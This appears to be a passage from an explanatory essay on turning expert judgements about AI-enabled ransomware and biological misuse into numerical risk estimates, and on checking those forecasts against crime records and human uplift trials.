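The argument for using numbers is that verbal ratings are just as uncertain but make the uncertainty harder to see. Two officials can agree that a risk is "low" when one means one in a hundred and the other means one in a million. If they write down a figure for each stage, they can see where they disagree. When the ransomware experts did this, they found that much of their dispute was about how criminal networks recruit, which researchers can study without testing any AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* points out that nuclear power regulators also rely on expert estimates. But those regulators also have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail.

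The numbers seem worth producing if the government publishes them as ranges, with the assumptions behind them. The range for ransomware is too wide to set a budget, but it can show which inputs add the most uncertainty. In biology, the most useful result so far may be the finding that nobody has good estimates for the hardest practical stages. A single national probability of catastrophe would be much harder to justify, because it would hide the assumptions that experts need to debate.

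### Checking the estimates before a catastrophe

Waiting for an epidemic is a poor way to test the forecasts, even setting aside the deaths. A century without one would not clearly show whether 0.3 per cent or 1.5 per cent was the better estimate of the yearly chance. The probability of such a century is 74 per cent at the lower rate and still 22 per cent at the higher one.

Predictions about common crimes can be checked much sooner. The baseline for the ransomware scenario is 128 successful attacks a year, and that number would typically vary by about 11 through chance alone. If experts predicted that a new AI model would double the number of attacks, one year of good records could show whether they were wrong. The records would have to come from insurers and the police as well as from AI incident reports, since many victims keep quiet and most ransomware attacks are far too small to meet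 California's reporting threshold.

A rise in attacks would not prove that AI had caused it, so it would help to also predict which parts of an attack would become more successful. The experts expected strong AI to be much more useful for breaking in than for negotiating a ransom. If successful break-ins increased while the share of victims who paid stayed the same, that would fit their prediction. If only the ransoms grew, the cause would probably be something else.

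Trials with people can test how closely benchmark scores track the help a model really gives. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using the results of past trials to predict, from benchmark scores alone, how much a new AI model would help someone do harm. Researchers would then run new trials as spot checks, or whenever the prediction crossed a set threshold. Suppose they predict from the scores that a model makes novices 1.5 times as successful at a laboratory task, but a trial with a harmless substitute shows that it makes them three times as successful. The government would then know, before anyone had attempted an attack, that its estimates were too low.

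Passing these checks would only partly support estimates of the worst disasters. Ransomware gangs attack often, because they want money. In SaferAI's scenario for a large power company, the attackers work for a state and want to be able to cut the electricity during a future political crisis. Insurance claims can show how good such attackers' tools have become, but they can't predict when the government will decide to use them.
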